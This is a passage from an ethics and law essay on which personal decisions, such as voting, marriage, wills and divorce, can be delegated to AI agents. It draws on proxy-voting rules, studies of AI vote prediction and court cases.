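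Still, a person who lets an agent choose loses less than Kozlovski suggests. He holds that someone facing options on a par needs to commit to one. Chang thinks it is also rational to drift, which means choosing without committing, perhaps because one path is easier or will please one's parents. She writes that "law schools are populated with drifters." Letting an agent choose looks a lot like drifting, and the new student can still commit to music after she arrives. Chang also finds hard choices among hairstyles and toaster ovens, so if parity were enough to reserve a decision, even some minor purchases would have to be reserved.

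In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang welcomes machines' help with decisions. She does not want to bar them from deciding, and doubts that any government could enforce a ban, but she wants them to recognise a hard choice and bring in a human at that point. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a publicly funded project she leads on how AI systems handle such choices. However, Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that agents built to optimise several objectives at once cannot identify hard choices, and that adding a human to the process is not enough in many settings.

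Someone who rejects parity has much less reason to accept Kozlovski's conclusion. The main rival view is that one career is better but the person cannot tell which. If that is right, a faultless agent that knew which was better could tell her. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang says that ethics, law and economics all rest on the mistaken assumption that there are only three ways to compare values. She replies to the rival view that some hard choices leave nothing to discover. For example, someone choosing a dessert has the final say on which tastes better to her now. For other choices, Chang says that people can be sure enough to act, just as someone on the way to work can be sure enough that she switched off the kitchen lights to keep going. Her reply is more convincing for desserts than for careers, since people are often wrong about how a career will turn out.

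### Powers that a person cannot give away

The legal scholar Margaret Radin argues that some things are too closely tied to a person to be treated as goods for sale. In a passage that Boni-Saenz quotes, she says that thinking of personal attributes as interchangeable objects threatens personhood because "it detaches from the person that which is integral to the person". She also fears that market language will dominate how people understand such things.

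Radin writes about markets, and a person who delegates a decision sells nothing. Boni-Saenz himself extends Radin's argument to delegation in order to answer it. The extended argument is that if the law lets others decide whom we stay married to or who inherits from us, we may lose the part of life in which we build our identities and relationships.

Arthur Kuflik, a philosopher, argued in 1984 that people cannot give away their autonomy, though he accepted guardianship for those who have lost the relevant abilities. Kuflik (1999), in *Computers in control*, applies a similar idea to machines. A person may reasonably defer to a human or computer with greater expertise, but must check from time to time that the expert is doing what they authorised, and be ready to withdraw the authority. Kuflik is protecting the person's power to supervise, which they can keep while delegating many decisions.

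These checks would never catch a mistake by a faultless agent. But Kuflik also thinks it can matter who brings about an outcome, as with the daily crossword or a present for a friend. A completed crossword is no use to someone who wanted to solve it. He argues that a meaningful life requires people to use their own faculties. Someone who handed every decision to a faultless agent would have the career, home and friends they would have chosen, but would have made very few of the choices themselves.

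That consequence is a good reason not to delegate everything, no matter how accurate the agent is, but it helps much less in identifying which decisions to reserve. Few people would think that letting an agent pick a pension fund damages a person, and delegating one large decision may not do so either. Radin concedes that no formula shows which things are personal, and that each case needs a moral judgment. Her argument and Kuflik's therefore support a limit on how much a person hands over in total and a permanent right to take it back, but not a list of reserved decisions.

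### What people owe each other in person

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that some people have a right to a human decision even if an AI system would reach the same one. Her main examples are decisions by judges and doctors. She thinks a defendant facing life in prison deserves to hear the sentence from someone who decided it and who appreciates what it means for the defendant. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight, and treats it as part of recognition respect, the respect people deserve simply as moral agents. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, similarly argue that some government decisions need an accountable human however good the algorithm's output is.

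Susienka writes about people who hold authority over others or share responsibility for a society. The argument extends fairly naturally to someone choosing a spouse, despite the different position, because the other partner also expects something from a particular person. Lenman (2001), in *On Becoming Redundant or What Computers Shouldn't Do*, explains why with the example of conversation. A machine may produce the right words about a friend's illness or pay rise, but it does not care about either, and much of the point of conversation is that another person does. Similarly, an agent that proposes marriage on its principal's behalf may have predicted correctly that he would propose, but his partner has not received a proposal from him. Kuflik's example of a present for a friend also fits better here than with the crossword.

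Susienka already assumes that the machine is right, so a perfect predictor would not change this argument. A more human machine might not change it either, because she doubts that AI can bear moral weight and adds that even if it could, it would lack the relationship that creates the obligation.

The argument is limited because the other person can often waive the claim to personal reflection, as when a friend is happy with any present, and because many decisions involve no one with such a claim. For example, a patient deciding about her own knee operation may owe her doctor a clear answer, but she hardly owes him her personal reflection. Voting is harder to classify. Susienka suggests that citizens may stop feeling responsible for their society if AI infers their preferences from their data and acts for them, but she gives no measurements to support this prediction about habits.

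### When nobody decides

Reserving a decision has a drawback when the principal does nothing, because a default then takes effect. Boni-Saenz objects that barring delegation does not prevent a decision, and his argument is strongest when he describes what happens instead. If nobody may seek a divorce for a man without capacity, he stays married. If he has no will and nobody may make one for him, the state divides his property under its intestacy rules when he dies. For a patient, the default may be no treatment, even for a serious but curable illness.

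Legislatures chose these defaults and could choose others, so the defaults are not neutral. Boni-Saenz imagines a law under which the state takes all property at death, and another that makes couples renegotiate their marriage every five years. He thinks letting a general rule decide for a person harms them more than letting a guardian who knew them well decide. He compares the guardian to a wheelchair, which lets someone travel, though in a different way from most people.

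Boni-Saenz writes about people who have lost capacity, but a capable person who never gets round to deciding can end up in a similar position. Suppose a woman has meant for ten years to make a will leaving her house to her partner, whom she never married, and her agent has read dozens of messages in which she says so. If she dies before making the will and the local intestacy rules favour her brother, he gets the house.

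Part of Boni-Saenz's argument also applies to a user who has put off making a will. The intestacy rules are no more neutral for her than for someone with dementia, and it would be wrong to call the result her choice. But his case for delegation rests on equal access to important decisions, and she already has access. He also says that nobody has to divorce, make a will or seek health care in order to live with dignity. She may have put off the will because she is less sure about her partner than her messages suggest. Even if her agent knows exactly what she would write, she may not want to write it now.

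Her situation is also easier to remedy than that of someone who has lost capacity. The agent can draft the will, find two witnesses, book a time and remind her every week. Boni-Saenz notes that people sometimes miss an opportunity because of obstacles such as a lack of money, rather than by choice. An agent that removes the obstacles addresses most of his concern without making the decision.

The remaining case is that she has a stroke or dies before signing. If she survives the stroke without capacity, she has become the kind of person Boni-Saenz had in mind, and a default that ignores ten years of clear statements is hard to defend. He mentions defaults tailored to individuals, but doubts that they would work as well for personal decisions as for financial ones. A legislature could still try one, for instance by letting a court use the agent's draft as evidence of her wishes. This would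 be a conditional reservation, because nobody would have decided for her while she could decide for herself.

### The right to let someone else choose

A different objection applies when a capable user has thought about a decision and wants the agent to make it. Reserving the decision then overrides her choice for her own good. *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017) discusses a principle that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI. On that principle, the human decides whether to delegate and may hand any other decision to the machine.

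Medicine offers support for letting users delegate decisions. Walker (2020) observes in *Value of choice* that a patient has good reason to leave a choice to her doctor if she thinks the doctor judges better and has her interests at heart. She may not care which of two very similar antibiotics she takes, but still value having the opportunity to choose. Walker explains this with the idea of symbolic value from Scanlon's *The Significance of Choice* (1986). Roughly, the opportunity shows that others regard her as competent to run her own life. A rule against delegating could suggest to her that they do not.

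The usual reply depends on whether the person can revoke the delegation. If she can inspect what the agent has done, reverse it and dismiss the agent, she remains in charge, and there is little reason to interfere. Kuflik's requirement of continuing oversight rules out a permanent grant of authority, because it would bind her even after she changed her mind.

Being able to withdraw an agent's authority does not protect the user if the result is permanent. An agent might consent to surgery on her behalf, and dismissing the agent after the operation would not undo it. Even a reversible result may become permanent if the agent reports it too late. Chang makes a related point about commitments. A person can stop being committed to a partner from one moment to the next, but if the couple has married, that person may owe alimony after the divorce.

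An anti-paternalist could object that people who are free to make permanent decisions themselves should also be free to delegate them. But a user who delegates such a decision accepts a permanent result without knowing what it will be, whereas someone who chooses sterilisation knows what she is choosing. People do sometimes knowingly accept this uncertainty, as when a patient lets a surgeon decide during an operation how much tissue to remove. The difference therefore justifies requiring the agent to ask the user while she can still say no, but it is a weaker reason for refusing her instruction if she hears the question and still tells the agent to choose.

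A better answer to the anti-paternalist is that other people can be entitled to have the user decide something herself. If a user's partner is entitled to have the user, not her agent, consent to their marriage, a rule requiring this protects the partner and doesn't override the user's judgment about her own good.

### Which decisions belong on a list

Taken together, these arguments suggest asking two questions about a decision, on the assumption that the agent is accurate and loyal:

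- Does somebody else have a claim to the principal's own act?
- Does the choice have no best answer until the principal commits to one, would that commitment shape much of their life, and would it be too late to reverse the result when they learned of it?

A decision belongs on the list if the answer to either question is yes. For the second question, all three parts must be true, because parity alone would include choosing between toasters, and posting a letter would count if permanence were enough. The case for reserving a decision is weaker when it rests only on the second question, because that case depends on Chang's disputed account and must outweigh the user's own wish to delegate.

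The reason for reserving a decision also affects whether anyone else should ever be allowed to make it. If another person is entitled to the principal's own act, no substitute can provide it, so nobody should decide for the principal even after the principal loses capacity. If the reason is that people should shape their own lives, it has much less force once they no longer can. Boni-Saenz's objection to defaults then applies, and a surrogate who knew the person should be able to decide. English law roughly follows this pattern in its rules on marriage and medical treatment. Its ban on consenting to sexual relations for someone else fits less well, because the danger of abuse explains the ban better than any claim the partner might have.

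Marriage is on the list because of the partner's claim. Donating a kidney is on it because the donor cannot get the kidney back and may have had to weigh a sister's health against her own, with no best answer. The musician's career is borderline because she can leave the conservatoire after a term, but by then she will have paid the fees and turned down the accounting job. Choosing a pension fund can involve more money than any of these decisions, but the options can mostly be ranked from better to worse, and the saver can usually switch.

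Whether a man should reserve the choice of his life insurance beneficiary depends on what the agent tells him. Neither his sister nor his former wife has an obvious claim to his personal attention, though choosing between them may well be a hard choice in Chang's sense. He can normally change the beneficiary while he is alive, provided he knows whom the agent has named.

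## Voting

The two questions do not easily settle whether an agent may choose how its user votes. One ballot almost never decides an election, and most people's lives change little whichever way they vote, so the second question hardly applies. If people should choose their own candidates, it must be because they owe it to someone else. Election law offers a stronger basis for such an obligation than Susienka's worry about citizens' sense of responsibility.

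### Proxies for absent voters

In the United States, people generally cannot delegate a vote unless a statute allows it. Gleason applied this rule in *Election law, voter registration application* (1998), a Florida Attorney General opinion whose number suggests that it actually dates from 1978. A bedridden 89-year-old woman could not sign her name or make a mark, and her daughter, who held her power of attorney, wanted to sign the voter registration form for her. No court had declared the woman incompetent, so she was still entitled to register and vote. Gleason concluded that the daughter could not sign, because registering and voting are too personal to delegate without a statute, and Florida had none. Texas let certain relatives register a voter, so a legislature could have solved the problem. The woman kept a right that she had no obvious way to use, and Boni-Saenz objects to this kind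 of result.

Maryland Regulations' *Powers of Attorney* (2000) forbids delegating the right to vote to "any other person", by power of attorney or otherwise. If AI agents are tools, as DeMott views them, a voter who lets one fill in her postal ballot has not delegated her vote to another person. This rule would then not stop her, though other election laws might.

Britain, France and the Netherlands let absent voters appoint a proxy, within limits. According to the British government's guide *Voting as a proxy for someone else*, one person may vote on behalf of two others, or four if at least two of them are registered abroad, and should first find out which candidate each of them wants. *Proxy Voting* (2024), a schedule to the Elections Act 2022, makes it an offence for voters to apply to appoint someone as their proxy at a parliamentary election if they know that person already acts for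 four or more others.

French voters appointing a proxy need not explain their absence, but they must prove their identity at a police station, gendarmerie or court, or with a certified digital identity. According to Service-Public's *Proxy voting*, a proxy may hold only one authorisation made in France, and at most three in total if the others come from abroad. A voter who changes her mind can still vote in person if she reaches the polling station before her proxy does. The Government of the Netherlands' *Can I let someone else cast my vote for me?* states that a proxy may cast two proxy votes, which must be cast together with their own. The voter must request the proxy and name both the party and the candidate. Offering to vote for other people and buying proxies are both crimes.

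The Venice Commission advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law. Its Code of Good Practice in Electoral Matters (2002) allows proxy voting only under very strict rules, including a limit on how many proxies one voter may hold. The Commission also wants countries to prohibit family voting, in which one relative controls how the others vote.

Under the British guidance and the Dutch rules, the voter makes the decision and the proxy carries it out. An AI agent that inferred its user's choice of candidate from their email would be making the decision itself. The limits on how many votes a proxy can cast are also hard to reconcile with AI. A dishonest Dutch proxy can misuse at most two votes, but a company whose agents voted on behalf of five million people could change an election's result with one faulty update.

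### What the secret ballot adds

Suppose someone offers a voter $50 to vote for candidate A. She can take the money, vote for B in the booth and tell the buyer she voted for A. He cannot check, so he has little reason to pay. An employer who threatens to sack B's supporters cannot check how they voted either.

This protection works only if the voter cannot prove how she voted, even if she wants to. If some employees can prove how they voted, their employer can demand proof from everyone and treat a refusal as an admission. One voter's proof therefore makes other voters less safe, and the Venice Commission's code treats secrecy as a duty as well as a right. Voters are entitled to have everyone else vote in a way that leaves no proof, and no individual voter can waive that for the others.

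An AI agent that casts votes would normally leave proof of how its user voted, because it keeps a record of what it does. A controlling husband could ask to see his wife's record. A buyer could pay people to install an agent instructed to vote for A, and the agent would then deliver those votes. Even an agent that made no mistakes would have this problem. Human proxies create a smaller version of it. They know how the voter asked them to vote, but they cast the vote in secret, so nobody can confirm that they obeyed.

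Online voting makes this a practical problem. Estonians have been able to vote electronically since 2005 (Pournaras, 2025, *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*). Estonia lets people vote again and counts only the last vote, so someone who watches a person vote cannot be sure that vote will count. But a vote buyer who controlled the voter's agent would also see any replacement vote the agent cast.

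Reserving the choice of vote for the user would still let an agent submit a ballot that she had completed herself. The argument from secrecy rules that out too. People who cannot mark a ballot alone are a reasonable exception, because they already give up some secrecy to a human helper, and software that kept no record might expose them less.

### The case for AI delegates

The physicist César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy" in 2018. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) places it between representative and direct democracy. Parties offer voters a bundle of policies, so someone who prefers one party on health and another on taxes has to give up her preference on one of them. She could vote on each proposal separately, but few people have time to study hundreds of them. In Hidalgo's scheme, each citizen trains a software agent, sometimes called a digital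 twin, which learns her views and represents her on each proposal.

This argument is better than it may first appear because citizens do not vote on most of these proposals now, so the agent would replace a politician's judgment more often than the citizen's own. But a politician votes in public and answers to thousands of constituents, whereas only the citizen could notice that her digital twin had misunderstood her.

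A second proposal is for AI representatives to vote on behalf of people who don't vote, using what is known of their views. Pournaras puts average turnout around the world in 2024 at 61%, and points out that abstention can change a result. Some people abstain as a protest, but others abstain because they lack digital skills, take little interest in politics or distrust institutions.

In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe a public website they built where agents deliberate for their users. Each agent interviews its user and stores the answers in a text document. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those it judges it knows enough about. It writes an opinion in the user's name, may propose a joint statement, and ranks the proposed statements. The site then combines the rankings to pick the statement with the broadest support.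 When a new statement arrives, the site places it in the middle of each earlier participant's ranking until that participant's agent returns. Users can edit everything afterwards, but they may not know that a discussion took place.

### How well delegates represent people

In an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 participants compared pairs of proposals, drawn from 67 in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, and made 8,719 choices. Gudiño-Rosero, Hidalgo and a colleague trained six language models on data from half of the participants and used them to predict the other half's choices. LLaMA-2 was the most accurate, at 76.7%, and three other models reached about 70%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models usually beat a rule that left-wing participants choose Lula's proposals and conservatives choose Bolsonaro's. All six were more accurate for liberals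 than for conservatives and centrists, and for graduates than for non-graduates.

These models predicted each person's choices from only a short description, such as a 26-year-old liberal man in Rio de Janeiro with a master's degree. An agent with years of someone's messages might do much better. But the participants chose between two proposals at a time, and predictions get harder with more options.

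*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) gave six language models the traits of real voters and compared the resulting ballots with the real ones, using more than 50,000 simulated voters in 363 voting scenarios. For American presidential elections with two candidates, the ballots agreed 84.5% of the time. In Aarau, Switzerland, residents divided ten points among at least three of 33 local projects. Agreement there, measured by comparing projects in pairs, was 5.7% for the actual vote and 28% for a hypothetical vote in a survey. A conventional machine-learning model did slightly better than the language models.

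AI matched the collective results more closely than the individual ballots, especially when Aarau's votes were counted with a method called equal shares. This method gives every voter an equal part of the budget, to spend only on projects that the voter supported. Under this method and a similar one, human and AI results agreed by 69.9% on average, well above the figure for funding the most popular projects. AI representation also worked better for likely abstainers than for voters picked at random. But these likely abstainers had voted, and Majumdar and colleagues identified them from survey answers about skills, engagement and trust. People who don't vote may be harder to represent, and some have no settled preference for an AI to infer.

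Habermolt offers evidence from people who chose to use a delegate. By May 2026, the site had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues scored how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, with higher scores meaning more alike. Opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent first interviewed its user on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 autonomous opinions began with the same phrase. Longer user profiles did not make the opinions more distinctive. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but it suggests that the model's tendencies were replacing some of what users thought.

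Users rarely corrected their agents. Of 91 people who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents, only eight had ever revised one, despite weekly emails that picked out an action for review. The other 83 may have been satisfied with what their agents submitted, or may never have looked at it. Correcting a user's profile changes only future opinions, so mistakes in earlier discussions remain unless the user finds and corrects each one.

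It is also unclear whether an agent should vote according to its user's wishes or its own judgment of the user's interests. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) describes an experiment in which a language model read a voter's biography and voted yes or no on a policy. The model was instructed to act either as a delegate, which follows the voter's wishes, or as a trustee, which judges the voter's interests. The two roles could produce opposite votes from the same biography. Somebody has to choose between them, and if the company that makes the agent does, it partly decides how the user votes.

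### How accurate delegates can elect the loser

Overall accuracy can hide errors that change the winner. Suppose that 52% of ten million voters support A, 48% support B, and everyone votes through an AI delegate. If the delegates vote correctly for 85% of each camp, they cast 780,000 of A's votes for B and 720,000 of B's votes for A. These errors nearly cancel, and A wins with 51.4%.

Now suppose the delegates are right about 80% of A's supporters and 90% of B's. A loses 1,040,000 votes and gains only 480,000, so B wins. In general, if *s* is A's true share of the vote, *a* is the accuracy for A's supporters and *b* is the accuracy for B's, A's share of the votes cast is *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *b*).

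| Accuracy for A's supporters | Accuracy for B's supporters | Overall accuracy | A's share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 52.0% |
| 85% | 85% | 85.0% | 51.4% |
| 83.6% | 86.4% | 84.9% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 90% | 84.8% | 46.4% |

If agents are equally accurate for voters in both camps, and that accuracy is above 50%, their errors shrink the leader's margin but cannot reverse it. In this case, an accuracy gap of less than three points between the camps is enough to produce a tie.

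Models' actual errors do fall unevenly across groups. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had two models predict the votes of Americans surveyed around the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. The samples were 3,793, 1,978 and 5,141 people who reported voting for one of the two main candidates. The researchers gave the models each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics. For the 2020 election, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted 84.8% of the votes correctly, but it underestimated support for the Democrat by 10.6 percentage points among men, 3.5 among women and 10.8 among people with at most a high school education.

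Claude's error across the whole 2020 sample was 3.1 points. An error of that size against the leader would reverse a 52–48 result. The smaller model, Llama, was off by 1.4 points in 2020 but by 8.3 in 2012.

Most of the obvious remedies did not reduce Claude's errors. Asking Claude five times and taking the majority answer did not help, because it gave the same answer every time for more than 99% of people. Telling Claude not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community more than doubled its largest error for a racial group in 2012 and 2020. Withholding the voter's education cut Claude's largest error for an education group by 64%, but withholding race raised the average error for racial groups by about 40% in both models.

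A personal agent would know its user far better than these models did, and its errors might be much smaller, but this would be difficult to check in a real election. Qi and colleagues could measure bias because people had reported their own votes. If everyone delegated their vote, there would be no human votes to compare with the agents' choices.

Defenders correctly reply that an election without delegates is distorted too. In the same example, if 55% of A's supporters and 65% of B's vote, turnout is about 60% and A loses with 47.8%. If AI delegates then vote only on behalf of the people who stayed home, with 85% accuracy in both camps, A wins with 51%. If accuracy is 80% for A's supporters and 90% for B's, A still loses, but with 49%, which is closer to the true 52%.

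So biased delegates can improve on abstention, at least if nonvoters have preferences like everyone else's. But supporters of A can respond to low turnout by voting next time, and parties can see from the published figures where they need to campaign. An error inside a model is harder to see and harder for voters to correct. Pournaras takes AI representation seriously but concludes that participation is irreplaceable.

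### Why shareholders can use proxies

Many people own shares through a mutual fund and routinely delegate their votes to its manager, who has little idea of what they want. Some large managers now let investors choose among ready-made voting policies, but only 2% of eligible investors joined Vanguard's pilot, according to Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*. They propose giving each investor an AI representative that learns their preferences and estimates the probability that they would support a proposal. The fund would weight each estimate by the investor's share of its money. If a fund has two investors, one with $90,000 and a 60% probability of supporting a proposal, and one with $10,000 who would certainly support it, estimated support is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1, or 64%.

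Fulay and colleagues expect shareholder voting by agents to have some of the same problems as elections, including unequal accuracy across groups and investors who stop paying attention, but the case for reserving these votes for the user is much weaker. A shareholder's votes come with the shares they own, so they can buy more votes, and they can usually sell if they dislike how the company is run. Citizens have one vote each, cannot sell it, and have to live under the result. Buying influence is an ordinary part of owning a company but defeats the purpose of an election, so shareholder voting does not need to prevent people from proving how they voted.

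A shareholder's vote mainly protects the shareholder's own investment, and people can usually let someone else exercise a right that exists for their own benefit. The importance of the decision does not explain why a public election is different, since a vote on an oil company's climate policy may affect more people than a village election.

### Predicting, advising and casting

An AI system can predict a vote without affecting anyone's right to cast it. In the Brazilian study, the answers of 5% of participants matched the whole group's preferences with an R² of about 30%, and adding a model's predictions raised this to about 75%. That could make a small survey much more useful, though a prediction about a named person can still expose views they wanted to keep private.

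Advice leaves the choice with the voter, and an AI agent can give good advice. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) describes a test of Gemini 3 Flash on 6,022 Germans who had answered a survey after the 2025 election. The model received each person's policy preferences and priorities. In a slim majority of cases, it recommended a party closer to the person's views than the one they had supported. In just over 10% of cases, the recommendation risked a worse match. Just under 70% of recommendations agreed with an expert model, but Gemini recommended the far-right AfD too often and smaller parties such as Die Linke too rarely.

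If Gemini had cast those votes, it would have overruled more than half of the voters to get a closer match on policy. Some of them may have misunderstood the parties and might welcome the correction. Others may have distrusted a party's leader or voted tactically, which a list of policy preferences would not show. A voter who receives the recommendation as advice can take such reasons into account. Advice has risks too, since experiments have found that chatbots can shift voters' preferences, and a small bias could matter if millions of people consult the same model.

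In public elections and referendums, other voters have a claim to a ballot in which nobody can prove how anyone voted. That claim supports reserving the decision to the voter without exception, as English law does. A city that wants to know which playground its residents would prefer could still reasonably consult their agents, provided it treats the answers as estimates and lets residents vote for themselves. An agent can also help reduce abstention without choosing a candidate. It can check that its user is registered, explain the ballot, apply for a postal vote before the deadline and remind her to post it.

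## Marriage, divorce and wills

Election law keeps a vote personal by making it secret, whereas people must marry and make wills in front of witnesses, in a form set by law. Divorce involves fewer formalities and depends more on who may file.

### What formalities are for

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the best-known account of formalities in a 1941 article on contracts. According to Kennedy's *From the Will Theory to the Principle of Private Autonomy* (2000), Fuller found three reasons for requiring a form. A form provides good evidence of what people agreed, makes them think carefully before they commit themselves, and clearly separates promises that courts will enforce from those they won't, so people know which kind they are making. People who skip the form don't get the legal effect they intended, however clear their intentions.

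Fuller's functions fit weddings and wills at least as well as contracts. The person who makes a will is called the testator.

| Function | At a wedding | In a will |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | An official and witnesses hear both partners consent, and a register records it | A signed document and two witnesses remain when the testator can no longer explain anything |
| Caution | Giving notice, waiting and standing up in public all give the partners time to reconsider | Calling in two people to watch a signature makes it hard to sign absent-mindedly |
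| Marking the act as legal | Set words separate a marriage from an engagement or a party | Signing and witnessing separate a will from a draft, or from a remark that "you'll get the house" |

Scholars of wills usually add a fourth function, which *Wills Formalities in the Twenty-First Century* (2019) calls protective. Independent witnesses make it harder to cheat or bully the testator.

None of these functions is meant to establish who made the choice. The cautionary function comes closest because it gives a testator a chance to object, but it depends on her doing so.

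Fuller also asked how far the circumstances of a transaction already serve the purpose of a legal formality. Before AI, making a will was usually slow. The testator wrote it out by hand, or sat in an office while a lawyer asked what should happen if her husband died first. Those questions made her think, whatever the statute required. An agent that produces a finished will in a minute removes most of that deliberation, so nearly all the caution has to come from the signing ceremony.

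### Marriage by proxy

The United Nations' *Convention on Consent to Marriage, Minimum Age for Marriage* (1964), opened for signature in December 1962, makes personal consent an international standard. Article 1 requires both partners to give full and free consent, "expressed by them in person after due publicity", before witnesses and an official with the power to marry them. The preamble calls for complete freedom in choosing a spouse and an end to child marriage and the betrothal of young girls. The drafters were presumably worried about parents choosing on a daughter's behalf.

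The second paragraph of the article makes an exception for one absent partner, but not for two. The official must be satisfied that the circumstances are exceptional. The absent partner must also have consented before a competent authority, in the way the law prescribes, and must not have withdrawn that consent.

The *Dutch Civil Code*, in an older English translation, also requires partners to appear in person before the registrar. For compelling reasons, the Minister of Justice may let a representative appear instead, if a formal deed authorises that particular person. The code makes a promise to marry unenforceable, though someone who backs out after the couple has given formal notice may owe compensation for the other partner's actual financial losses. An AI agent that accepted a proposal for its user would therefore not bind her to marry.

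Montana is more permissive and is the only American state that lets both partners be absent from the wedding. An absent partner may authorise a third person in writing to take their place. At least one partner must live in Montana or be on active duty in the armed forces. The United States signed the 1962 convention but never ratified it, so the convention's limit of one absent partner does not bind Montana.

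The Catholic Church accepts proxies too. Canon 1105 of its Code of Canon Law requires a special mandate to marry a specific person, and the proxy must carry it out personally. If the absent partner revokes the mandate before the ceremony, the marriage is invalid, even if the proxy and the other partner don't know.

Suppose a soldier overseas authorises a friend to stand in for her at her wedding to Tom. She has already settled the main points, which are whether to marry and whom. In the terms used for the tenant's lease, the friend who attends and says the words carries out her decision rather than making one. Proxy marriage therefore relaxes the rule that both partners must be present, but leaves the choice with them.

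The proxy may still have a small decision to make. If Tom mentions on the morning of the wedding that he has large debts, the friend has to choose between going ahead and telephoning her. The canon-law rule on revocation protects her if she changes her mind, but she can't reconsider because of debts she doesn't know about, so a good proxy would call. An AI agent might well be better at this than a friend, since it could reach her within seconds, but both Montana and the Church require the proxy to be a person.

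The exceptions also differ in how much caution they require. A soldier who marries under the convention's exception must still appear before an authority, though she can do so before the wedding and in a different place. In Montana she can sign a document at home, and an agent could have given it to her with several others to sign.

### The Zwolle wedding

On 19 April 2025, a couple held their wedding in Zwolle, in the Netherlands. A friend acted as registrar for the day, and the couple wanted him to keep the ceremony relaxed. The law firm Buren's *オランダ 判例速報* (2026) includes a Japanese translation of the court judgment on the marriage, which reproduces part of his text. The friend asked the man to promise to stand by the woman today, tomorrow and every day after that. He asked the woman whether she chose the man again today, so that they could go on supporting, teasing and hugging each other.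 He then declared them "not only husband and wife, but above all a team", as translated in Arab News' *Dutch couple's marriage annulled due to ChatGPT speech* (2026).

Dutch law requires both partners to declare that they accept each other as spouses and will faithfully fulfil all the duties that the law attaches to marriage. The friend's text did not include this declaration.

According to NL Times' *Couple denies using ChatGPT for wedding ceremony after court annuls marriage* (2026), one guest noticed a problem and asked the municipal registrar supervising the ceremony whether the couple should repeat their "I do" at the cake cutting. The registrar thought that unnecessary, but a colleague later listened to the audio recording and found that the legal text was missing. The municipality then had to inform the public prosecutor, who asked the court to strike out the marriage certificate.

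The couple admitted that the declaration was missing but argued that this was not their fault, that the registrar could have corrected it on the spot, and that they had meant to marry whatever the wording. They asked to keep at least the wedding date, which they had chosen because it was special to them (DutchNews, *Dutch couple are "not married" due to ChatGPT speech fail*, 2026).

On 5 January 2026, the court ruled against them. It found too little ground to treat what they had said as equivalent to the statutory declaration. Without that declaration, the court reasoned, the couple had never married, so their certificate was wrong. On that reasoning the ruling was not an annulment, although newspapers called it one. The judge understood why the date mattered but could not disregard the statute. The couple have since married again.

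The judgment attributes the ceremony text to ChatGPT, but the couple told the broadcaster RTL Nieuws that their friend wrote it himself and only asked ChatGPT whether it was legally valid. If the couple's account is right, either ChatGPT's answer was wrong or the friend didn't follow it. ChatGPT didn't decide anything about the marriage in either account.

The decision to marry was entirely the couple's own, judged by who settled the main points. Their guests, a municipal official and an audio recording could all confirm it. The couple still did not meet the formal requirements for a legal marriage, because the words that mark the act as legal were missing.

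In the opposite case, the marriage would be legally valid. Suppose two people's agents matched them from among ten thousand profiles, arranged their meetings, set the wedding date and wrote the speeches, and neither person has thought much about it. If they stand before a registrar and repeat the statutory sentence, they are married. An official can check that they said the sentence but not how they came to want to marry, and few people would want officials to try. Parents and matchmakers have long had some influence on that decision, and dating apps now do too.

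Consenting in person partly satisfies the partner's claim, which is the reason marriage is on the list of reserved decisions. Each partner hears the other consent, but neither learns whether an agent made the other's choice unless the other says so.

### A low bar for capacity to marry

Courts are much less strict about how well someone must understand marriage. The Law Society of Ireland's *Court backs marriage right of cognitively impaired* (2025) describes a November 2025 ruling by Judge Geoffrey Shannon of the Irish Circuit Court on a man with an intellectual disability, known as AB, who wanted to marry his partner of more than twenty years. The residential centre where AB lived asked the court to declare that he lacked capacity. It argued, and two experts agreed, that he did not appreciate the legal and financial consequences of marriage or divorce.

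The judge set a deliberately low standard. A person must understand, in broad terms, that marriage is a binding union that changes their civil status, that it brings duties such as mutual support, and that it may have legal or financial consequences. They must also consent freely. He found that the experts had not given AB the relevant information in advance or helped him to understand it, and he declined to make the declaration.

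This low bar makes it easier to accept an absolute rule that nobody else may consent to marriage on a person's behalf. Under that rule, a demanding test would prevent AB from marrying at all, which is the kind of result Boni-Saenz objects to. The court avoided that by making it easier for AB to qualify to decide for himself. An agent could help in the same way by explaining what marriage changes, in simple words and as often as necessary.

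The ruling also makes it harder to argue that the law leaves the decision to marry to the couple because people ought to reflect on it deeply. A registrar needs each partner to consent freely and in person, but a rudimentary understanding of what marriage means is enough.

### Divorce

American courts have mostly refused to let guardians seek a divorce for the people in their care. Boni-Saenz takes *Worthy v. Worthy*, an 1867 Georgia case, as the model. Mary Worthy married in 1858, and by late 1865 her husband had sent her to an asylum. Her father sued for divorce on her behalf, alleging that her husband had repeatedly committed adultery while she was there.

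The court held that the right to sue for divorce was strictly personal to Mary. Her father might be outraged, but nobody could know whether she was too. The criminal law could punish adultery, and only death could end her marriage without her consent.

Later courts added other reasons. Some compared a guardian to a parent, who cannot end a child's marriage either. In 1943, New York's highest court cited the state's interest in preserving marriages. In 1981, a New Jersey judge thought the divorce case he was hearing was really a fight over an inheritance. A Kentucky court had accepted in 1943 that its rule might leave some people with no way to divorce.

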